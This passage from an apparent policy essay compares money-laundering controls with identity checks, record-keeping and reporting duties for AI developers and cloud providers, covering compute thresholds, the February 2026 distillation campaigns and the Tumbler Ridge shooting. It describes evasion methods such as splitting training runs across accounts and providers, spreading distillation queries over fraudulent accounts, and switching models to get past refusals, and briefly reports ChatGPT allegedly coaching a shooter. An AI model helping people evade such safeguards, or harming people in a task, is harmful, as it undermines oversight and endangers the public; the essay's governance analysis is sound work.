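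The provider also has to decide when to reset its count. A company that rents 1,000 B200s for everyday work would reach 10^26 operations in about three and a half years, perhaps without training a large model. Currency transaction reports avoid this problem because they are based on total cash transactions in one business day. Since a training run can last for months, a cloud provider would have to count by project or over a much longer period.

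### Dividing the run among accounts

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations evenly among several accounts that nobody links to each other. With ten accounts, each uses 3.1 million B200-hours, which cost about $17 million. With 100, each spends about $1.7 million and looks like an ordinary business customer. Egan and Heim suggested that providers might first warn customers at 50% of the threshold, but splitting the run among just three accounts would keep each one below that level.

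A training run is harder to split across accounts than a cash transaction, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and accounts training the same model together need fast connections. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers can often recognise large-scale training from technical data such as how accounts are connected.

But the developer can also split the run over time by saving the partly trained model, copying the file to another provider and continuing training there. With 20,000 B200s, it would spend about three weeks at each of three providers. None of them would see more than a third of the run unless they compared their customer lists.

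### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is partly why Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of the threshold.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. In 2024, when governments were setting their first thresholds, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the requirement halved about every eight months. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho guessed in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it falls much faster, by tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about sixtyfold, which means halving every two months.

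The table applies these rates to a model that needs 10^26 operations today, using the November 2026 price for newer chips.

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Rental price after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $47,000 |

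The sixtyfold estimate depends partly on subjective weights, and Ho calls the evidence in general "pretty shoddy". He thinks much of the progress may come from better data, and some from methods that help most in very large training runs. If those methods account for much of the progress, someone with a small cluster would benefit less than the table implies. But even at the slowest of the three rates, the model would need only an eighth as much computing after two years.

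*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Lowering the threshold in response would subject more harmless customers to checks. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, a provider would have to check companies that spend less than $2 million on a project.

Inflation makes money thresholds stricter over time, but prices have taken about 30 years to double, whereas the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than four months if Ho's best guess is right.

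Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Ansari argues that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a count that excludes the computing used to answer questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives another example, GPT-5, which took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

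### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also saves compute. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A rival who distills a model without permission can split the questions among accounts, as a launderer splits cash among transfers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of carrying out such attacks on Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

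| Developer | Exchanges | What it mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The developers got the accounts through services that resell access to Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

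Anthropic connected the accounts through what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

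These details come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals and used the disclosure to argue for export controls. It said other companies had corroborated some of its findings, and its explanation of how it linked the accounts is at least specific.

The comparison with structuring is good but not perfect. Structuring avoids a known reporting threshold, but these developers were evading a ban on Chinese customers and trying not to look like one large user. They also had a practical reason to spread their requests, since many accounts gave them more capacity. And structuring is a crime, whereas Anthropic complained that the developers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

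The practice continued after it was exposed. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests a day per account. Any per-account limit low enough to catch that would also catch nearly everyone else.

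### Acting on behaviour

A behaviour trigger prompts an identity check when an account's activity looks suspicious, much as a clerk's suspicion does at a money service business. It works well against distillation because accounts can still be linked when a customer splits requests among them. Anthropic can now require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This resembles the financial rule that a firm must stop using simplified checks once it becomes suspicious.

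Monitoring account activity can also catch a criminal using an honest customer's account. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company's identity documents would have been valid, so only a change in the account's activity could have revealed the thief.

The disadvantage is that the developer must wait for suspicious behaviour, and by then the customer may already have what they wanted. Innocent people can also look coordinated. If 200 students use accounts paid for by their university and submit the same exercise an hour before the deadline, they share a payment method, a pattern and a time, just as DeepSeek's accounts did. After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts because fraudsters often exploited them, so some honest students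 probably have to prove more than before.

### Acting on capability

Under a capability trigger, the developer checks the identity of a customer who wants help that could do serious damage, however little they use the model. For hacking and biology, this tracks potential harm better than counting messages. Most people who use AI for emails or homework would never have to show identification. The developer can also test each new model's capabilities, so the trigger still works when training becomes cheaper.

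Customers can evade it by splitting their work across models instead of accounts. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers used another company's model for requests that Claude was likely to refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking ability but gave up because of the safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. The bird flu researcher got around the regional ban, but the safeguards still limited the harm. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help.

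The harder problem is deciding which requests are dangerous. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, for what they described as largely medical purposes, and Anthropic's biology filter mostly let them continue. The filter was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from inventing new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably infer intent with a filter in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced help with biology is through programmes for trusted users.

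Such a programme would mostly check harmless people. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity from institutions linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The burden would at least fall on specialists, who usually have an employer and a professional record to show. Experts without either would find the checks harder to pass.

### Three customers under each trigger

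| Customer | Amount | Capability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology student | No check | A check or refusal if she asks about dangerous pathogens | Probably no check, but a false alarm is possible |
| Small penetration-testing firm | Probably no check | A check before it gets help with attacks | Probably a check, because its normal work looks like crime |
| Start-up renting 20,000 chips | A check as it approaches the threshold | No check until somebody can test the model | A check if its usage doesn't match its stated plans |

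The student uses too little to reach any sensible amount threshold, and questions about how cells divide would not set off a capability trigger. But if her thesis is about how bird flu adapts to mammals, the model may refuse to help. OpenAI's biology programme did not accept individuals in June 2026, so her university would have to apply. A behaviour trigger might also fail to distinguish her from the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's case if she uses a privacy-focused email address and connects through a server in another country.

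The penetration-testing firm may spend less on AI than an ordinary software company, so an amount trigger would probably miss both the firm and a criminal gang of the same size. A behaviour trigger would flag both, but scanning a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the owner has agreed to it. The capability trigger suits this firm best because the firm can prove its business before it starts work, for example through Anthropic's route for small testing firms.

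An amount threshold suits the start-up better than the other customers. If the start-up trains one model continuously on 20,000 B200s, it will reach the EU's 10^25 operations in about six days and 10^26 in about 64 days. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, with a threshold of 10^26, it would get its first warning after about a month. A capability trigger can't help at the beginning because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, though someone could test early versions during training.

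The start-up might be running a finished video generator for millions of customers rather than training a model. Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt that use, but it can produce the same bill. Besides looking at technical data, the provider can check whether the plan fits the company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar check for chip sales, in which the seller compares the buyer's declared use with its actual business. A two-year-old company with ten employees and no products would need to explain a bill of $2.6 million a day.

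## What must be recorded, and who is told about a suspicious customer?

A money service business generally has to keep its records for five years and report suspicious customers to a government body without telling the customers. AI companies could easily keep the same identity records. But the record of what an AI customer did is usually the conversation itself, which is much more private than a payment slip, and some business customers have contracts under which nobody keeps it. No government body collects reports about suspicious AI users, so each company decides when to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to call the police about a user who killed eight people in Canada the following February.

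### What a money service business keeps

The FATF's Recommendation 11 requires firms to keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct each transaction. Firms must also keep identity records for at least five years after the customer leaves, or after a one-off transaction. A firm may therefore discard the details of a 2019 transfer but must keep the sender's passport number if she is still a customer.

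For a transfer of $3,000 or more, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be made and retained by financial institutions* (2017) requires the sender's firm to keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's firm. It must also keep the recipient's name, address and account number if the sender supplied them. For a walk-in customer, it must add the type and number of the identity document and the customer's taxpayer number, or a note that the customer has no taxpayer number. The firm that pays out the money must check and record the recipient's identity in much the same way.

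The firm must be able to find these records by the sender's name, but it can otherwise store them however it likes. The five-year period also applies to records of money orders bought with cash, and the Treasury can ask to see those records "at any time", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

The whole record of a transfer would fit on an index card. It doesn't even have to include the reason for the payment.

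### From the clerk to the financial intelligence unit

Suppose the clerk in Houston becomes suspicious of the cleaner who keeps sending $2,900. The clerk would normally tell the firm's compliance officer, who in a small shop may be the owner. According to the eCFR, the officer's duties include making sure the firm files its reports and keeps its records. The officer can look at the cleaner's earlier transfers and ask the clerk what the cleaner said about them.

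If the firm is still suspicious, it must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first noticing the facts behind the suspicion. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone the police or another law enforcement agency immediately. These rules appear in the eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. If two firms handled the same transfer, one report is enough, provided it contains all the relevant facts.

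The report goes to FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, which is the national body that receives and analyses such reports. Unlike any single firm, FinCEN receives reports from all of them. If the cleaner used a different remittance company every day and three of them became suspicious, FinCEN could connect the three reports. Investigators who already have a name can also search its database.

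The firm keeps a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. It must show the documents to FinCEN or to any law enforcement agency, and the rule doesn't require the agency to get a warrant first.

Filing a report doesn't oblige an American firm to stop serving the customer. A British firm, however, may be committing a crime if it carries out a transaction that it suspects involves criminal money. It can protect itself by asking the National Crime Agency for consent, which the agency has seven working days to refuse.

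### Why the customer must not find out

The firm, its staff and its agents must not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists. If a court orders the firm to hand over a report in a private lawsuit, the firm must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Government officials are under a similar ban. The ban is meant to stop a launderer from moving the money or destroying evidence. It also protects the clerk, who may have to serve the same person again.

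This secrecy can harm an honest customer. If the cleaner's $2,900 really is her brother's monthly nursing-home fee, she will never learn that somebody reported her, so she can't correct the mistake. She probably can't sue either. According to the eCFR, a firm that reports a possible violation, whether voluntarily or because it has to, is protected from liability to anyone for making the report and for not telling the person it reported. The FATF's version protects only reports made in good faith, but it applies even if the firm didn't know which crime it suspected.

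Without this protection, a small shop might reasonably be more afraid of a lawsuit than of the regulator. The protection gives firms good reason to report too much, because filing a doubtful report means only extra paperwork, while failing to file one may break the law.

### What firms may tell one another

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, also lets American firms that have registered for the scheme share information with each other about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. The law shields these firms from liability when they follow its rules. FinCEN lists money service businesses among the eligible firms. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that the scheme also covers information about fraud, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026).

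Two remittance shops in Houston could use this information-sharing scheme to discover that the same woman had sent $2,900 from each of them on the same day. They could then file a joint report. Sharing can also clear a customer. In an example from FinCEN, a firm learns more from another institution and decides that it doesn't need to file a report. But the scheme is voluntary, and a shop that hasn't registered can't take part.

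### Identity records carry over easily

An AI company that checks a passport can record much the same details as a remittance clerk and keep them for as long. India requires cloud companies to keep customers' details for at least five years after the customers leave. American AI developers have no comparable rule. Anthropic calls itself the "data controller" for the documents that Persona collects, so it decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page on the checks doesn't give a period.

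Such records are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. They let the police find out who was behind an account, and they help a developer recognise someone it has already banned.

### The record that matters is the conversation

The rules on transaction records are much harder to apply to AI. An AI company's usage logs record which account sent a request, when, and how long the answer was. That can be enough to expose distillation or resale, as it was when Anthropic noticed thousands of accounts sending similar requests at coordinated times. It is rarely enough to identify weapons work or hacking, because a customer planning to poison somebody can leave the same usage log as one writing a toxicology essay.

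To tell the difference, somebody has to read what the customer wrote. The nearest equivalent of the remittance firm's index card is therefore a transcript, which may run to thousands of words and include details of the customer's illness, marriage or unreleased software.

Companies keep these transcripts under several different arrangements, and usually for much less than five years.

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
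|---|---|
| American transfer of $3,000 or more | Five years |
| American suspicious activity report and its documents | Five years from filing |
| Requests and answers on OpenAI's ordinary API, under its 2025 terms | Normally up to 30 days |
| Conversations that Anthropic's systems flagged as breaking its rules, under its 2025 terms | Up to two years |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Retention required, with some exemptions; the programme's help page gives no period |
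| OpenAI's Daybreak | Depends on the customer's separate retention terms |
| Zero-data-retention contract | Normally not kept after the model has answered |

Keeping records for thirty days may be enough to catch a reseller whose accounts are still active. But police investigations often start later than that, and a developer that has deleted its June conversations can't search them for earlier examples of a new kind of misuse it learns of in December.

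Under zero data retention, the developer deletes customers' requests almost immediately. Its classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but afterwards nobody can reread it, check whether the classifier was right or connect it with other requests. This matters most when someone divides a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. Most customers who want these contracts have good reasons, such as a duty to protect patients' records. Financial law makes no similar exception, and a remittance firm must keep its record of a $5,000 transfer however respectable the customer is.

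### Retention in the trusted access programmes

Anthropic requires data retention for its Cyber Verification Program so that it can monitor for misuse. By default, it also requires that people be able to review conversations that its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. On Google's agent platform, customers have to switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use.

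As an exception, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic may therefore keep the fewest records on some of the customers that have its loosest safeguards. It presumably exempts only organisations it trusts, but a remittance firm must keep records even on its most trusted customers.

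Anthropic is also preparing a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would suit a bank that doesn't want information about its security weaknesses kept on someone else's servers. Its value as a safeguard will depend on whether a dishonest employee could delete the evidence before anyone asked for it.

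OpenAI's approval of a customer for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which the customer must arrange separately with the company. A project with zero data retention must also have what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing set up before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, the company's specialised hacking model.

### Nobody collects the reports

When remittance firms in Texas and Ohio both suspect the same man, their reports end up in one database. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to tell anyone when they ban a user, and no public body is responsible for connecting the cases if both ban the same person.

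The main exception is child sexual abuse material. American online services don't have to search for it, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Canada also requires internet services to report it and restricts what they may reveal about their reports. So governments can build a reporting system for online services, but these laws cover material that is nearly always illegal to possess, while asking about explosives or network security is usually legal.

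California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model, but not the names of suspicious customers. In June 2026, as part of the deal that put Fable back on sale, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to the US government, but that promise binds nobody else.

A company that wants to report a user also lacks the broad legal protection that remittance firms have. The US Stored Communications Act lets certain communications providers give the authorities a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. How far the law covers chatbots is unsettled, and an ordinary suspicion is far less than this exception requires.

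### What the companies do instead

AI companies usually respond to a suspicious customer by banning the account. A ban takes effect at once and doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court. But it alerts the user, which the financial rules are meant to prevent. The user can then open another account, switch to a rival or download an open-weight model, and the company that best understood the danger can no longer see what they are doing.

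Companies also publish threat reports that show other developers what to look for, such as the one in which Anthropic described the dating-app fraud and the chikungunya research. But these reports usually leave out the names of individual users and may appear months after the events, so they are less useful for acting against a particular user.

Developers share some information more directly. Anthropic said it had passed technical indicators from the distillation campaigns of February 2026 to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Developers have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against distillation because they are its victims. They have less reason to tell a competitor about a user who alarms their staff, and no scheme like section 314(b) clearly protects them if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

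Every AI company sets its own policy on contacting the police, as Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, explained in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI identified the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, through its abuse detection for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

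OpenAI employees debated a referral to the police, but the company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet its internal threshold, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). The Standard quoted the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

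On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. More than two dozen people were injured. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

By 26 February OpenAI had changed its policy and said the new version would have sent her messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

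A rule like the one for remittance firms would very probably have produced a report in June. An American firm must report when it has "reason to suspect" a crime, a much lower standard than a credible or imminent plan, and employees debating whether to call the police presumably have such a suspicion. It is harder to say whether a report would have saved anyone. The police might have known other things about her that made the messages more alarming, or they might have visited once and found no grounds to act.

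The lower standard would also produce many reports about people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 10,000 writes something each year that gives reason to suspect violence. The company would send 50,000 reports a year, or about 137 a day, to police forces worldwide. Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

### What Canada proposed

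The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would regulate both social media and chatbots, but only services whose user numbers exceed a threshold the government has yet to set, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce it.

The bill responds to the problem at Tumbler Ridge without requiring anyone to call the police. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A remittance clerk has to hide a suspicion from the customer, but under this bill the user would find out immediately. That makes more sense for a desperate user who might accept help than for one who is already planning an attack.

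Each company would also have to send the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

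The company must publish the plan but leave out the circumstances of police notifications and any other details about them that could prejudice an investigation. This resembles the secrecy of suspicious activity reports, except that the public would normally still learn the number of notifications and the standard the company applied.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked a requirement to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) is still asking for "a clear national reporting threshold", which would at least stop each company from choosing its own. The federal government might be able to add a reporting duty later without a new law, since another clause requires chatbot companies to adopt any measures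 that regulations prescribe for users who threaten violence.

The pressure grew in September 2026, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

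Bill C-34 was still in committee in early December 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), members will consider amendments in the new year, and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass.

### Surveillance of thought and research

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public. The Logic pointed out that regulating chatbots would mean dealing with "much more intimate and private content" than earlier Canadian social media bills did. A novelist may ask how to hide a body, and a historian may spend weeks on terrorist propaganda. If they thought the police might read their questions, some would stop asking. A teenager with violent thoughts who would otherwise have accepted help might stop too.

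The Canadian government's legal review of Bill C-34 lists freedom of thought and expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions objects that chatbot companies would become intermediaries between users and the police, would have unclear duties, and would face penalties of up to 3% of their global revenue.

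The objection is stronger against a reporting duty than against the bill as introduced, which has no penalty for failing to call the police. Developers already scan conversations automatically, so a duty to report would change who hears about a suspicion, not whether anyone looks. That change matters because a mistaken report may bring armed officers to the user's door, which is worse than losing an account to a mistaken ban.

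A duty limited to threats to life and to cases that a person has reviewed would lead to fewer mistakes. Hard cases would remain, since people at OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and still disagreed.

### Legal demands and stolen documents

A court can order a company to produce anything it stores. In May 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

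American courts have also treated financial records as much less private than letters. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records of their accounts. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people do have such a right in the contents of their emails, and that the government needs a warrant to obtain them. Conversations with a chatbot are much more like emails than bank records.

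This makes it risky to copy the financial rule that gives any law enforcement agency access to the documents behind a suspicious activity report. For an AI company, those documents would be the user's conversation with the model. A reporting law could instead let the company send a short description of the threat and require the police to get a warrant for the rest, except in an emergency.

Storing identity documents creates a separate danger, because thieves want them too, and victims can't change their faces or dates of birth as they can their passwords. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents by compromising a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent in the documents to appeal decisions about their age.

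Anthropic's arrangement somewhat limits the damage from a breach, since a thief who broke into Persona's systems would find passports but no conversations. A developer could limit it further by keeping less data. The American rule for walk-in remittance customers requires shops to record only the type and number of the identity document, so they don't need a photocopy. An AI company could likewise keep the document number and the result of the check, and delete the passport picture and selfie once the time for an appeal had passed.

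## Who is responsible when access is resold?

In the United States, a money transmitter and the shop that serves its customers are both legally responsible for anti-money-laundering controls, and neither can transfer that duty to the other by contract. In AI, responsibility depends mostly on contracts. A person may use a model through a software product that runs on a cloud platform, and the developer may not know who the person is or what they asked. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restrict how customers of their security programmes can share access. The travel rule in finance requires institutions to send identifying information with a payment. A similar rule for AI could help developers recognise a dangerous user, but it could also give them sensitive information about users and rival companies.

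### Registering the principal and listing the agents

The FATF's Recommendation 14 requires countries to license or register money transfer firms. Countries can also register the agents who serve these firms' customers, or make each firm keep a current list of its own agents. Either way, the firm must include its agents in its compliance programme and monitor whether they follow it.

In the United States, a shop that only acts as an agent for a money service business does not have to register with FinCEN (FinCEN, 2004). The business it acts for, called the principal, registers and keeps a list of its agents. The principal's owner or controlling person signs the registration form, and FinCEN's *Registration Rule* requires the principal to keep supporting documents for five years, including details of who owns it. The principal updates its agent list every January and shows it to FinCEN or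 the IRS on request, according to FinCEN's *Money Services Business (MSB) Agent List*. FinCEN therefore doesn't automatically know which shops are sending money.

FinCEN's *Specific information about each agent* lists the details recorded for each agent, including its bank, the year it became an agent and the number of its branches or sub-agents. But a firm can't screen sub-agents if it knows only how many there are. One of Western Union's main agents in The Gambia was a bank that used a shopping centre as a sub-agent. The US government put the shopping centre on a terrorism sanctions list in December 2010. Western Union didn't notice for more than four years because its system stored the centre as one of the bank's locations, not as a separate company. Customers collected 4,977 payments there, worth about $1.275 million. Western Union reported the mistake itself and paid $401,697, according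 to *Enforcement Information for June 7, 2019* (2019) from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

A principal must keep a list of its agents. FinCEN's *Guidance on Existing AML Program Rule Compliance Obligations for MSB Principals* (2016) also requires it to identify the agents' owners, watch for changes in their business and evaluate how well they carry out their controls. It should have a procedure for agents that break the rules, which may mean ending their contracts. Both principal and agent must train their staff. They can agree that one of them will write the procedures for both, but each remains liable if the procedures don't exist, so a shop that is an agent of Western Union can't defend itself by saying that writing them was Western Union's job.

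### How Western Union handled its worst agents

In January 2017, Western Union agreed to forfeit $586 million, then the largest forfeiture by a money service business. It admitted aiding wire fraud and wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million*, fraudsters posed as relatives in trouble or promised people prizes, then told them to send money through Western Union. Some of the company's agents processed the payments in return for a share of the money.

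Western Union had recorded customers' complaints about fraud since at least 2004, and that year its security department proposed guidelines for disciplining agents. Any agent that paid out 15 transfers reported as fraud within 120 days would have been automatically suspended. The company did not adopt the guidelines. If it had, it would have taken action against more than 2,000 agents between 2004 and 2012.

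Some agents also helped customers structure transfers. One in Los Angeles sent more than $310 million to China in five years, half of it in illegally structured transfers with false identification. Western Union knew about the agent's conduct for at least five years, but employees fought to keep the agent because it brought in so much business. The company paid bonuses to agents that allowed structuring, and almost never reported agents' own suspicious behaviour to the authorities.

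The settlement required Western Union to discipline risky agents and report suspicious ones. A related order from the Federal Trade Commission required the company to block transfers to anyone named in a fraud report and to refund victims if it had failed to follow its own anti-fraud procedures.

Individuals can be liable too. In May 2017, MoneyGram's former compliance chief, Thomas Haider, agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years. FinCEN (2017) said he had admitted, among other things, failing to terminate particular outlets.

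Western Union's main problem was that its worst agents were profitable. An AI developer would likewise be tempted to keep a suspicious reseller that accounted for a tenth of its revenue. The developer could copy the idea of Western Union's security department and suspend resellers automatically after a set number of confirmed cases of misuse. A rate per thousand users would be fairer than a fixed number, though, because a company with a million users will reach 15 cases sooner than one with a hundred.

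### When a bank's customer is a money service business

A remittance firm usually needs a bank account. The bank sees the firm's deposits but not the customers whose money is in them. It must monitor whether the firm complies with the law, but American regulators don't expect it to monitor the firm's customers or their individual transactions, according to the law firm Vedder Price's *Bankers Take Note*. At a minimum, the bank should verify the firm's identity, confirm that it has the necessary registration and state licences, find out whether it is an agent for someone else, and assess its risk.

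This division of labour makes sense because the bank cannot question the cleaner. But Vedder Price also advised banks to find out how far they are accountable for a firm that does its job badly. Fear of that liability is one reason some banks have closed remittance firms' accounts.

A cloud company that serves a software business is in much the same position as a bank that serves a money service business. It can check whether the business has a sensible way of screening users, even if it can't screen those users itself.

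### The travel rule

Monitoring an intermediary doesn't identify who sent a particular payment, so finance also has the travel rule. The FATF adopted it in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, to help investigators trace terrorist money. In the United States it applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If the cleaner in Houston sends $3,500 to Manila, the firm she uses must include her name and address with the payment order it sends to the next firm in the chain.

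In June 2025, the FATF revised its travel rule. For payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals in different countries, the payment message must include the sender's name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). It must also include the recipient's name, country and town (CGAP, *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*).

The revision also established that the payment chain begins with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. This had become less obvious as apps and other companies took over parts of a payment. The recipient's institution also has a new duty to use the information to spot payments going to the wrong person, whether by fraud or by mistake.

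Card purchases are exempt from most of these rules. The payment includes the card number but doesn't have to include the cardholder's name and address. An investigator who needs the name can ask the bank that issued the card.

Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. The FATF was still consulting on draft guidance in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

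### The same chain in AI

Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys a program that helps its technicians analyse suspicious emails. A small software company makes the program using a model it rents through a cloud platform. A technician asks the program what a strange attachment does.

| Company | What it knows about the technician | What it can see of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Legal name, address and employment history | Only what the program logs for it |
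| Software company | Probably a name and work email address, which it may not have verified | Usually everything, since its program sends the request |
| Cloud platform | Usually nothing, though it knows the software company | It processes the request but may have promised not to read it |
| Developer | Usually nothing | Depends on the platform and the contract |

A remittance clerk sees both the customer and the payment, and sends the details to the principal. When AI access is resold, the hospital knows the technician best, but the developer is best at recognising a dangerous request. The software company knows something about both, but it may have five employees, none of whom can tell whether someone is analysing malware or improving it.

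The developer may also not see the technician's own words. The program might turn one click into 30 requests, each with instructions the software company wrote. If a request looks alarming, the developer has to work out whether the technician wanted something harmful or the program phrased a harmless question badly.

If the software company buys access directly from the developer rather than through a cloud platform, the developer can usually see the requests but still doesn't know who the technician is. An unauthorised reseller hides even the existence of other users, as in the distillation campaigns of February 2026.

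### What verified customers may pass on

Anthropic and OpenAI let software companies build ordinary products on their models without identifying every user. They are much stricter about the security programmes in which their models refuse fewer requests.

Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic first approves a customer for internal use. A customer that wants to use the program for its own clients needs another approval for each service or product, and Anthropic distinguishes three kinds.

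| Kind of offering | What the client gets | Does Anthropic allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Yes, with approval |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool, but no control over the model and no view of its raw output | Yes, with approval, for Defense Access only and with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one in which clients can prompt the model | Not yet |

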